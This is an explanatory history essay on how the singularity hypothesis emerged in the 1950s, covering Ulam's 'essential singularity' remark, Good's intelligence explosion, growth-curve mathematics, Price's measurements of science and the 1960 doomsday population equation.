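# The technological singularity hypothesis in the 1950s: accelerating change and self-improving machines

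## What the hypothesis claims and where it arose

The technological singularity hypothesis is the idea that history will reach a point after which human affairs could no longer continue in their familiar form, because technology is changing too fast or machines more capable than people have taken it over. The name became common only in the 1990s, but the ideas began as two separate claims that took shape between about 1948 and 1965, among a handful of mathematicians and computer pioneers in Britain and the United States.

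(a) Technological change in general is accelerating toward a break past which human life could not go on as before. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put this claim into print in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial to his friend, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation on the subject and called the break an "essential singularity."

In December 1958, the British statistician I. J. Good told an IBM audience that a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, starting a runaway process. He called this process an "explosion" in the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), and an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

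Neither claim implies the other. Technology could accelerate through nuclear power, medicine and transport without anyone building a machine that designs machines, and someone could build such a machine while other technology was advancing slowly. The claims also need different evidence. Accelerating change is an interpretation of a historical trend, so one has to measure the trend and ask whether it will last. Good's intelligence explosion is a conditional argument about a machine that did not exist, and no record of past inventions could settle it.

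The texts of the 1950s do not connect the two claims. Ulam's sentence does not mention machines, although he describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata a few pages later, and Good did not base his argument on a general acceleration of technology. Writers began to treat the claims together only later. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, present the intelligence explosion and the singularity as related ideas, and they trace the spread of the word "singularity" to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who drew heavily on Good. The phrase "recursive self-improvement", now the usual name for a process in which each gain makes the next one easier, also dates from after the 1950s. It is useful, but it suggests a more developed theory than Good had in 1958.

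### A program the machine can change

The stored-program computer made claim (b) thinkable. The American ENIAC of 1945 was electronic and fast, but its operators had to reroute cables and set switches for each new job. A stored-program computer avoids this by keeping its instructions in the same memory as its data. The stored-program idea goes back to the universal machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, a single device of fixed structure that can carry out any computation for which someone can write a table of instructions. The first working electronic stored-program computer ran at Manchester University in June 1948.

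An example in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) shows why the shared memory matters. One instruction tells the machine to add the number at position 6809 to the number at position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The machine might store this instruction as 6809430217, where the last two digits stand for the operation. Because the instruction is stored as an ordinary number, the machine can do arithmetic on it. Adding one million changes it to 6810430217, which performs the same operation on the number at the next position. A program can therefore rewrite part of itself while it runs.

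Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), writes that von Neumann was the first in his American design group to notice that a computer could alter the addresses in its own instructions. Turing used a more general form of this technique in a 1945 design, and it became the basis of his thinking about machines that learn.

Changing an address is bookkeeping, which is a long way from getting better at anything. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing said that a machine's power to alter its own instructions supplied the mechanism for learning from experience, "but this of course does not get us very far". (Few people can have read the remark at the time, since the bibliography *Turing Sources* gives 1986 as the lecture's year of publication.) The machine also needs some way to tell a good change from a bad one. Good raised the same difficulty in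 1958, when he asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its own methods of classification.

### What the machines could do

The Manchester machine had little storage by later standards. Turing put its capacity at about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes. He guessed that a computer would need around a billion digits, roughly 6,000 times as much, to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought ten million was practicable with the techniques of the day. He did not consider speed an obstacle, since the parts of a computer that most resembled nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells do. The main constraint was programming, and Turing estimated that he could produce about a thousand digits of program a day.

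By the end of the decade, some programs played checkers and chess, and others proved theorems in logic and geometry. Good credited this line of work with "some limited success". His lecture was mostly about a rival approach, the perceptron, a network of simplified artificial nerve cells. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was promoting it as a machine that could form concepts without detailed programming. Good found it hard to learn what perceptrons had actually done. They seemed able to tell shapes in the left half of their field of view from shapes in the right half, and were rumoured to be able to tell squares from circles. Rosenblatt had withdrawn his own theorems. A few pages later, Good went on to discuss machines that design their successors, so his argument owed very little to the performance of existing machines.

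### Brains, bombs and acquaintances

It owed more to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had named and made famous in the late 1940s. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had modelled the nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not, and had described networks of such cells using logic. This model treats the brain as a circuit, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took a similar view in his book *Design for a Brain*. Anyone who accepted this view had little reason to suppose that the human brain was the best possible circuit. But the view did not explain how to build a better one, and nobody in the 1950s was able to do so.

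The other influence was the physics of nuclear chain reactions. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each may split another nucleus or be lost, for instance by escaping through the surface of the material. The chain reaction grows if, on average, more than one neutron per split causes another split, and dies out if fewer than one does. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so there is a critical size above which the reaction grows. Ulam had worked on the mathematics of such multiplying processes in 1944 at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and in 1951 he and Edward Teller found the design on which later hydrogen bombs are based. "Critical" was an everyday word for people with this background. The term had spread well beyond them by 1950, when Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, and Good referred in his lecture to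 the "critical size" of a mechanical brain.

The bomb also made claim (a) urgent. Von Neumann did calculations for the first atomic weapons, chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles and joined the US Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1950s. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune*, he wrote that the "accelerating industrial revolution" had run out of the geographical and political room that once kept it safe.

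Most of these people knew one another. Good joined Turing's section at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, in May 1941, and the two worked together on German naval ciphers for nearly two years. The mathematician Max Newman later brought both to Manchester. Turing took up his post there in 1948, the year Good returned to government codebreaking. Ulam wrote that his friendship with von Neumann had lasted 25 years. He first visited the United States in 1935, at von Neumann's invitation, and both men later worked at Los Alamos.

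Turing and von Neumann link the two pairs. They got to know each other well at Princeton between 1936 and 1938, and according to Copeland, von Neumann offered Turing a job as his assistant at $1,500 a year, which Turing turned down. During the war, von Neumann urged colleagues to study Turing's 1936 paper. These ties are easy to overinterpret, however. Good cited von Neumann in the 1958 lecture for work on getting reliable results from unreliable components, not for anything about the pace of technology.

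### Three shapes of growth

Words like "accelerating" and "explosion" describe several kinds of growth with very different outcomes. The easiest way to tell them apart is by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large.

In exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals, such as every 10 years. Money at compound interest grows this way. The amount added each year keeps rising, but the percentage stays the same, and the quantity is finite at every future date.

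In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. If doubling the quantity also doubles that rate, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, such as 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20. If the quantity starts at 1, its formula is 20/(20 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 20, so the quantity grows without limit as *t* approaches 20, which is called finite-time blow-up.

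Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 16 and a starting value of 1, a quantity that would otherwise double every 10 years takes about 11 years to double the first time, 12 the second and 16 the third, and it never completes a fourth doubling.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
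| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.54 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20.00 | 3.19 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 200.00 | 3.35 |
| 20 | 4.00 | no finite value | 3.37 |

Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where the function has no finite value. No real population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must break before the date of its singularity, and the formula can at most be used to predict that break.

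The table also shows that the three curves are hard to tell apart early on. At year 10 they are still within about 6 per cent of one another, so slightly noisy data could fit any of them. This matters for claim (a) because "ever faster" describes all three at that stage, and two of them never lead to a break. It also matters for claim (b), because a chain reaction that multiplies by a fixed factor in each generation, with generations of fixed length, grows only exponentially. Blow-up requires the generations to become shorter as well, and Good's 1958 lecture gives no law of growth that would determine whether they do.

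### The main texts, 1948 to 1965

- **1948:** Turing, "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that he never published.
- **1948:** von Neumann, "The General and Logical Theory of Automata", a lecture.
- **1949:** von Neumann, "Rigorous Theories of Control and Information", a lecture at the University of Illinois.
- **1950:** Turing, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", in the philosophy journal *Mind*.
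- **About 1951:** Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk.
- **1952:** Ashby, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", a journal article.
- **1955:** von Neumann, "Can We Survive Technology?", in *Fortune*.
- **1958:** Ulam, "John von Neumann, 1903–1957", the memorial containing the word "singularity".
- **1959:** Good, "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata", the IBM lecture of December 1958.
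- **1959:** Arthur Samuel of IBM, "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers".
- **1965:** Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", based on talks of 1962 and 1963.

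## The word "singularity" in Ulam's tribute to von Neumann

Ulam's sentence is on page 5 of his memorial article, which the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published in 1958. He writes that one conversation was about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and about changes in the way people live. To Ulam, this trend "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in what he calls the "history of the race", a point after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour, and Ulam does not mention the conversation again.

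Ulam claims only that the trend appears to be heading for a break, which is less than people often suppose. He gives no date for the singularity or for the conversation, which could have taken place at any point in his long friendship with von Neumann. He also does not name the people who took part.

Ulam does not mention machines here either. Elsewhere in the article, the best candidate for the technology the speakers had in mind is nuclear energy. According to Ulam, von Neumann believed that its release would change human society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery. As a very young man he had already expected nuclear energy to "change the order of human activities" within his lifetime, a phrase similar to "human affairs, as we know them". Ulam also discusses computers at length, but mostly as instruments for calculations that nobody could do by hand.

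### From draft to print

The archive of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor since 1933, holds an earlier version of the article. Ulam sent it on 30 December 1957 to the Institute's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. Ulam called it a "tentative and preliminary first draft" (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). He had written it quickly to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it, and he asked for advice, especially on what to omit or add. The singularity sentence is on page 8 of the typescript, with the same wording as in the published version. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that he liked the way the article alternated between the intimate and the formal, and that he would not change a word.

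Ulam did change some words between the draft and publication. He changed "perhaps" to "probably" in calling von Neumann the most brilliant of the scientists who came out of Budapest in his generation, and "divination" to "intuition" in describing the powers of the mathematicians von Neumann admired. He also added an anecdote about a drive past some Civil War battlefields. Since he revised this part of the article and kept the singularity sentence unchanged, it is hard to dismiss the phrase as a hasty slip.

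Oppenheimer's letter is weaker evidence than it looks. He wrote a few lines praising a long article as a whole, and did not say that he had been present at the conversation or had ever heard von Neumann use the phrase.

### Whose word was it?

Writers often credit the word to von Neumann. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder states that he was the first to apply it to technological development. Her evidence is Ulam's sentence, which is too loosely worded to prove this.

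Ulam put von Neumann's own words in quotation marks. Just before the singularity sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that civilisation may come to value abstract science less: "The interests of humanity may change", von Neumann said, and other things might occupy people's minds. The singularity sentence that follows has no quotation marks.

Ulam was more exact about who had said what when he recalled another talk about growth later in the article. He had "advanced the fear" of what he calls a Malthusian divergence, in which physical science and technology grow geometrically (2, 4, 8, 16) while mathematics grows only arithmetically (2, 4, 6, 8), and von Neumann replied that this might happen. The singularity sentence does not say which of them made which point. It also says that the trend "gives" the appearance of approaching a singularity, where a report of someone's past opinion would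 more naturally use "gave". Ulam uses its phrase "history of the race" again when he summarises von Neumann's views on nuclear energy in his own prose.

There is also some evidence that the phrase "essential singularity" was von Neumann's own. The whole passage is about his opinions and conversation, and in the next paragraph Ulam says that von Neumann would comment on historical and social matters "with a mathematician's formulation", often ironically. "Essential singularity" fits that description well, but Ulam had the same habit, as "Malthusian divergence" shows.

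Ulam talked about von Neumann at length in 1974 with the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, but he did not mention a singularity, although the transcript, *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, shows several natural openings for the story. He said that von Neumann's speculations on automata and the brain were, to his taste, among von Neumann's most important work, and regretted that his friend had not lived to see how computers had changed everything. In *Vita*, extracts from his memoirs published in 1987, Ulam remembers car journeys from his Harvard years on which the two men talked without a pause about "everything from mathematics to literature", but he does not say that they discussed the future of technology. Ulam wrote the phrase in 1958, in an account of a conversation that presumably included von Neumann, and neither later source establishes whether von Neumann said it.

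### Poles and essential singularities

Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form *x* + *iy*, where *i* is a square root of −1, and can be pictured as the point in a plane with coordinates *x* and *y*. Its modulus, or size, is its distance from 0. A point on a line can be approached from only two sides, but a point in a plane can be approached from any direction. Kinds of singularity differ in how the function behaves along these different directions.

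An isolated singularity is a single point where a function is undefined, although it behaves well everywhere nearby. Mathematicians call the singularity removable if giving the function a suitable value at that point makes it behave well there too. For example, (sin *z*)/*z* is undefined at 0 because of the division by 0, but it approaches 1 as *z* approaches 0 from any direction, so setting its value there to 1 removes the singularity.

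A pole is a more serious singularity. The function 1/*z* has one at 0, where its size goes to infinity from every direction. Its size is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at a distance of 0.01. A pole is still easy to remove by multiplication. Multiplying 1/*z* by *z* leaves the constant 1, and multiplying 1/*z*² by *z*² does the same. Hossenfelder points out that the new function still carries much of the information in the old one.

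With an essential singularity this remedy fails. The standard example is *e*^(1/*z*), where *e* is the number 2.718…. Written out as a series, it is

1 + 1/*z* + 1/(2*z*²) + 1/(6*z*³) + …

There are infinitely many negative powers of *z*, so no single power of *z* can cancel them all. The behavior near 0 depends on the direction of approach.

| Distance from 0 | Size of 1/*z*, any direction | Size of *e*^(1/*z*), from the right | Size of *e*^(1/*z*), from the left | Size of *e*^(1/*z*), along the imaginary axis |
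|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 |

The function grows without bound as the variable approaches 0 from the right, and it tends to 0 as the variable approaches from the left. Along the imaginary axis, the vertical line through 0, its modulus stays at 1, but its value moves around the circle of radius 1 faster and faster, making about 14 full turns between distances of 0.1 and 0.01 from 0. The function therefore has no limit at 0, finite or infinite.

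The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any region around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex number as its value infinitely many times, with at most one exception. For *e*^(1/*z*) the exception is 0, since no power of *e* equals 0. The function equals 2 at points about 0.16, 0.08 and 0.05 away from the singularity, and at infinitely many points closer in. It also equals −7, or a million, at infinitely many points near the singularity. Even if we know that a point is very near the singularity, we can therefore say almost nothing about the function's value there.

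### Infinite speed, failed prediction or plain English

The word "essential" is hard to reconcile with the obvious reading of Ulam's sentence, that the speed of change becomes infinite. His subject is "ever accelerating progress", and hyperbolic growth would fit that reading. But a hyperbolic curve such as 20/(20 − *t*) has a pole, not an essential singularity, and a mathematician who had that kind of curve in mind could have said "pole", or just "singularity".

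This objection is good but not decisive, because history reaches any date from one side only. The function *e*^(1/(20 − *t*)) has an essential singularity at *t* = 20, and as *t* approaches 20 from earlier dates it shoots up, from 2.7 at *t* = 19 to about 22,000 at *t* = 19.9. The technical term is therefore compatible with infinite speed, but it adds nothing to the sentence if speed is all Ulam meant. Elsewhere in the article, he calls the rapid growth of science "exponential" or geometric, which is growth without a singularity. Von Neumann's 1955 worry about running out of room did not depend on an infinite rate either.

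The adjective "essential" may be ordinary English here, meaning something like "fundamental". In the same article Ulam writes of the "essential result" of a paper on algebra and the "essential consequences" of a spherical design for the atomic bomb. "Singularity" also has an everyday sense, a peculiar or unique event, and the passage is reminiscence rather than mathematics. But Ulam was writing for members of the American Mathematical Society, who knew "essential singularity" as a textbook term, and he was almost certainly aware of it when he put the two words together. He could still have used the term loosely, as mathematicians often do in conversation, for a break that nobody can smooth over the way one fills in a removable singularity.

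The remaining possibility is that the singularity marks a failure of prediction. Hossenfelder argues for it with *e*^(−1/*x*), a close relative of the function above. As *x* falls towards 0 through positive numbers, the function, its slope and all its higher derivatives go to 0. An observer at *x* = 0 who measured all these quantities would get 0 for each, as for a function that stays at 0 for ever, and so could not tell which of the two functions lay ahead. Hossenfelder infers from the context that von Neumann meant this kind of breakdown in predictability.

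Vinge, who later popularized the term, understood the passage in much the same way. SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, an entry on the word's history, quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge interpreted von Neumann as saying that progress would make the situation unknowable. He added that this was "not quite the same thing" as his own idea, which depended on technology creating something smarter than human beings. But Vinge, like everyone else, had only Ulam's sentence as a source, so his agreement adds no new evidence.

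### Analytic continuation

Better evidence comes on the next page of the tribute, where Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". History was von Neumann's main interest after science. He remembered the anecdotes in Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, and on the way to a meeting at Duke University he astonished his companions with minute details of the Civil War battles fought nearby. Ulam retold the Duke story in his memoir *Adventures of a Mathematician*, in a passage that *Von Neumann and Realpolitik* (2017) reproduces. It dates the trip to Christmas 1937 and adds that von Neumann read Thucydides and Herodotus in Greek.

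Analytic continuation is another technical term from complex analysis. It relies on the fact that if a function is smooth in the sense complex analysis requires, its values in one small patch of the plane determine its values everywhere it can be extended. For example, the series 1 + *z* + *z*² + *z*³ + … has a finite sum at every point less than 1 away from 0, and that sum equals 1/(1 − *z*). At *z* = 0.5, both the series and the formula give 2. At *z* = 2, the series becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which has no finite sum, but the formula gives −1.

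One can work out the function's value at 2 from the patch without knowing the formula. The series around 0 works only inside a circle of radius 1, because the function has a singularity at *z* = 1 and no such series can reach past the nearest singularity. But one can use the values inside that circle to work out a new series around another centre, say 0.8*i*, whose circle extends beyond the first. Repeating this around 1 + *i* and then 1.7 + 0.7*i* leads around the singularity to a circle that contains 2, where the series gives −1, the same value as the formula.

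This is a rather good picture of forecasting. The known past is the patch where the forecaster has the values, and the forecast extends them step by step beyond what anyone has observed. A singularity limits each step. If Ulam thought of von Neumann's forecasts in these terms, a singularity in history would be a point past which even someone with an encyclopedic knowledge of what has happened could no longer predict what comes next. The wording "human affairs, as we know them" suits that idea well, and the idea gives "singularity" a meaning that "very fast change" lacks.

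The link is still an inference. Ulam does not make it himself, and a paragraph about von Neumann's jokes separates the two passages. "Analytic continuation" is Ulam's description of his friend's mind, so it is evidence of how Ulam thought, but little evidence of what von Neumann would have meant by "singularity", if the word was his. The echo between human affairs that "could not continue" and analytic "continuation" adds little support. The typescript that Oppenheimer and Ulam exchanged has "analytic prolongation", a term for the same procedure that is close to the French *prolongement analytique*, and the echo appeared only when Ulam revised the text.

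The mathematics does not fit perfectly either. In the example above, the singularity that limits the first series is a pole, so a singularity does not have to be essential to be an obstacle, and the continuation goes round it. An isolated essential singularity can also be bypassed. The function *e*^(1/*z*) behaves wildly near 0, but its values in any small patch away from 0 determine its values everywhere except at 0 itself. Some functions, however, cannot be continued past a certain line, which mathematicians call a natural boundary. For *z* + *z*² + *z*⁴ + *z*⁸ + …, that line is the circle of radius 1, where singularities are packed densely all the way round. A natural boundary would have been the more exact metaphor for an absolute limit to forecasting. Ulam's metaphor can fairly be defended on the grounds that history, unlike a complex variable, cannot go round a point, but it still works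 only as a loose comparison.

Ulam had also seen von Neumann's forecasts fail, and he suggests that the fault lay in von Neumann's method rather than in a singularity. He writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were "amazingly correct". After 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it did not come. Ulam thought he may have taken too exclusively rational a view of historical events, perhaps because he relied too much on the formal theory of games.

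Ulam most likely meant a failure of prediction, because only that reading explains both the technical term and the material that accompanies it on the following page. The choice of reading affects what would count as evidence for his claim. If he meant infinite speed, the evidence would be a growth curve whose doubling times keep shrinking. If he meant that the past stops being a guide, a steep curve proves little, since people can predict it as long as it keeps its shape.

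## Accelerating change as it was measured in the 1950s

To test the claim that change is accelerating, one must specify a quantity, a period and whether the rate is an amount per year or a percentage. If a field of science has produced 1,000 papers and the total doubles every 11 years, it adds 1,000 papers in the first 11 years, 2,000 in the next 11 and 4,000 in the 11 after that. Its growth is accelerating when measured in papers per year, but is constant at 6.5 per cent a year when measured as a percentage.

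The historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, went further and proposed using the logarithm of such counts. He thought it was about as hard for an author to get from a first paper to a second as from the 10th to the 20th, or from the 100th to the 200th. On that scale every doubling is an equal step, so a field that seemed to be accelerating advances at a steady rate of one step every 11 years. The measured rate also depends on the quantity chosen. According to *Towards a Science of Science* (1966), American spending on research and development had been doubling every 5.6 years, about twice as fast as the scientific literature.

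Finite-time blow-up requires the strictest version of the claim, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

### A globe of fixed size

In "Can We Survive Technology?", published in *Fortune* in June 1955, von Neumann took it as known that technology was still accelerating and did not measure the acceleration. His subject was the consequences of growing technical power on a planet of fixed size.

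In von Neumann's account, the industrial revolution kept supplying more energy, better control and faster communication, and each of these made the other two more effective. He thought these gains had mostly not shortened the time things took, because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities. People instead used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, so their political and economic units grew. That growth could continue only while there was more of the earth to spread over. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to be adequate military units, and by 1955 better aircraft and communications might have been enough to make the Soviet Union too small as well. Nuclear weapons completed the process. A minor invention in that field could now decide a war before the other side had time to devise a defence.

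He expected the crisis to grow far beyond anything seen before by 1980, and looked for examples in the technology of the coming decades. He thought nuclear energy might become as free as air. Computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes already ran for long periods with only a few errors a day or a week. He had no doubt people would use them to control factories and plan economies.

Climate control would affect the whole earth most directly. Von Neumann thought that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and might have cooled the world by six degrees if it had stayed for 15. Spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over an ice field could melt the ice, for an investment comparable to building a railway system. A country that did this could change the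 weather a quarter of the way round the globe, so climate control would bind nations together more thoroughly than the threat of war had.

He argued that banning the dangerous branches of technology would not work, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together. As evidence, he noted that governments had worked hard to keep secret military science apart from open science, but the separation lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to be permanent, and the military value of the forbidden technique would reward anyone who broke it. Only a worldwide authority could enforce such a ban, and a world able to set one up would already have solved its international problems. He added that industrial civilisation was too attached to invention to accept a ban unless the disasters it feared had already happened.

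This is a good argument against permanent bans but a weaker one against delay. Von Neumann conceded that gaining a few years could matter in military secrecy, but did not ask whether a few years might also give governments time to adapt.

He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the revulsion against it after 1945 would last any longer than the revulsion after 1918. The remaining option was a long series of small, correct decisions, along with new political forms that he did not describe. He asked for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

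The essay is the closest thing in von Neumann's own words to the idea in Ulam's sentence, since in both, technology accelerates and the outcome is hard to foresee. Von Neumann wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, and that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong. New political forms would also count as a change to "human affairs, as we know them", in Ulam's phrase. But von Neumann expected humanity to come through, as it had before, and his limit is the size of the earth, which steady growth would also reach, only later. Speed matters to his argument because institutions have to adjust in time. Self-improving machines are not his theme either. The essay gives less space to computers than to the weather, and its computers carry out actions that people have planned in advance.

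### Papers and speed records

Price had begun measuring the growth of science five years earlier. In a talk in August 1950, published as *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951), he added up the entries since 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers. Between the world wars, the total grew exponentially with very little deviation, doubling every 10 or 11 years. The wars reduced the number of physics papers by more than any wartime stimulus increased it. British patents and the membership of learned societies followed similar curves.

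Price also looked at a single branch of mathematics, the theory of determinants and matrices. Starting from one paper in 1760, the total doubled every 11.8 years until 1880, which works out to roughly 1,160 papers by that date. After that, about the same number of papers appeared each year. Price suggested that a field attracts new workers in proportion to its activity while it is at the front of research, and keeps a constant staff once the front has moved on. If so, science as a whole can keep growing exponentially after individual fields stop doing so, as long as new fields keep opening.

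He knew the method was crude. It gives every paper the same weight, and he remarked that making such a measurement is much easier than finding out what one has measured.

By 1965 Price had extended the pattern to nearly 300 years, with a doubling every 10 to 15 years and a total increase of a little under a million times. He explained the growth in terms of citations. An average paper is cited about once a year, and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so each year there is about one new paper for every 12 existing ones, which is growth of about 8 per cent.

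Growth of this kind has no singularity, and Price was concerned with a ceiling. A reviewer of his work in The New York Review of Books pointed out that at the then-current rate, the United States would have two scientists for every man, woman and child within a century. Price believed that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old growth rate since about 1950. He calculated that free growth takes about three doubling times to reach saturation, which put the breakdown between 1980 and 1995. He thought world science could keep its old pace for longer because developing countries were catching up.

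Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim found in *The Price of Big Science* that the world literature was still growing exponentially. They counted this against Price, though he had predicted a ceiling mainly for the leading countries. Bornmann and Mutz produced a more awkward result for him. They sorted the references in modern papers by the year of the work cited, and found growth of under 1 per cent a year until the middle of the 18th century, 2 to 3 per cent until the period between the world wars, and 8 to 9 per cent from then to 2010. That would be acceleration in the strict sense. But authors cite recent work much more than old work, and papers that nobody cites any longer drop out of the count, so the method probably exaggerates the rise.

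The American sociologist Hornell Hart collected records instead of counts, including the highest speed at which anyone had travelled. Over the long run, his curves rose faster and faster. Individual technologies tended to improve along an S-shaped curve and then level off, so the acceleration came from new inventions replacing old ones. However, whether progress in speed appears to accelerate depends on the unit. Going from 10 to 20 miles an hour saves a traveller three minutes per mile, while going from 500 to 1,000 saves 3.6 seconds, so a curve that rises steeply in miles per hour flattens out in minutes per mile. A record speed also can never go down, and one test pilot can set it while everyone else travels no faster than before.

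Computers were improving faster than any of this. In "Defense in Atomic War", an article from his time at the Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years. He found this rate astounding, but it was still exponential growth.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science* from the University of Illinois, made the strict claim about world population, fitting it to a curve that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

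They started from a difference between people and other animals. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the population *N*, in proportion to *N*^(1/*k*), where *k* is a constant to be found from the data. The solution is

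*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the date and *t*₀ is the date of the blow-up, which they called "doomsday". To find the three constants they used 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ almost to 1960. The best fit was

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with a typical error of 7 per cent. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simple hyperbola. The time needed for the next doubling is then about half the time left until doomsday. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.503.) The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The statistical margin was plus or minus 5.5 years.

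For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. This number raised to the power 0.99 is about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a predicted population of 2.79 billion. The actual population was about 3 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other years in which the population passed a round number, using the United Nations milestones that FindEasy lists.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
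|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2 | 6% too low |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 | 7% too low |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6 | 11% too high |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 | 66% too high |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8 | nearly 6 times too high |

For November 2025, a year before doomsday, the formula gives 179 billion people. For 13 November 2026 it gives no finite number. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, estimates the actual population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83 per cent a year. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion. The forecast's margin of error does not account for the gap. With doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of the range, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives 31 billion for the middle of 2026.

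The length of their record gave von Foerster and his colleagues less reason for confidence than they suggested. They wrote that their data covered nearly 2,000 years and that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent further, which is correct in calendar time. But on their own curve the population doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

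Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. The paper's subtitle also makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it has for two millennia. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

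### When and why the fit failed

World population growth began to slow decades before the population fell behind the doomsday equation. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The equation gives a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was only about 1.6 per cent in 1963 and would not have reached 2.3 per cent until 1984. The population therefore grew faster than the equation required in the 1960s, and this lead kept it ahead for a generation after growth began to slow. In 1987, after more than 20 years of slowing growth, Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The real population began to fall behind around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

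Demographers had objected at once. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls one of them, Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would be proved unreliable in record time. It did prove unreliable, but this took longer than he expected. Another objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula breaks this limit in the spring of 2025, so it was certain to fail by then, but the objection gave no reason to expect that growth would start to slow in the 1960s.

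In the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why population growth slowed. The rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survived, further declines in mortality could add little, and only higher fertility could have kept the growth rate rising. Fertility fell instead, as people nearly everywhere came to want about two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for, and it happened without a central mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level.

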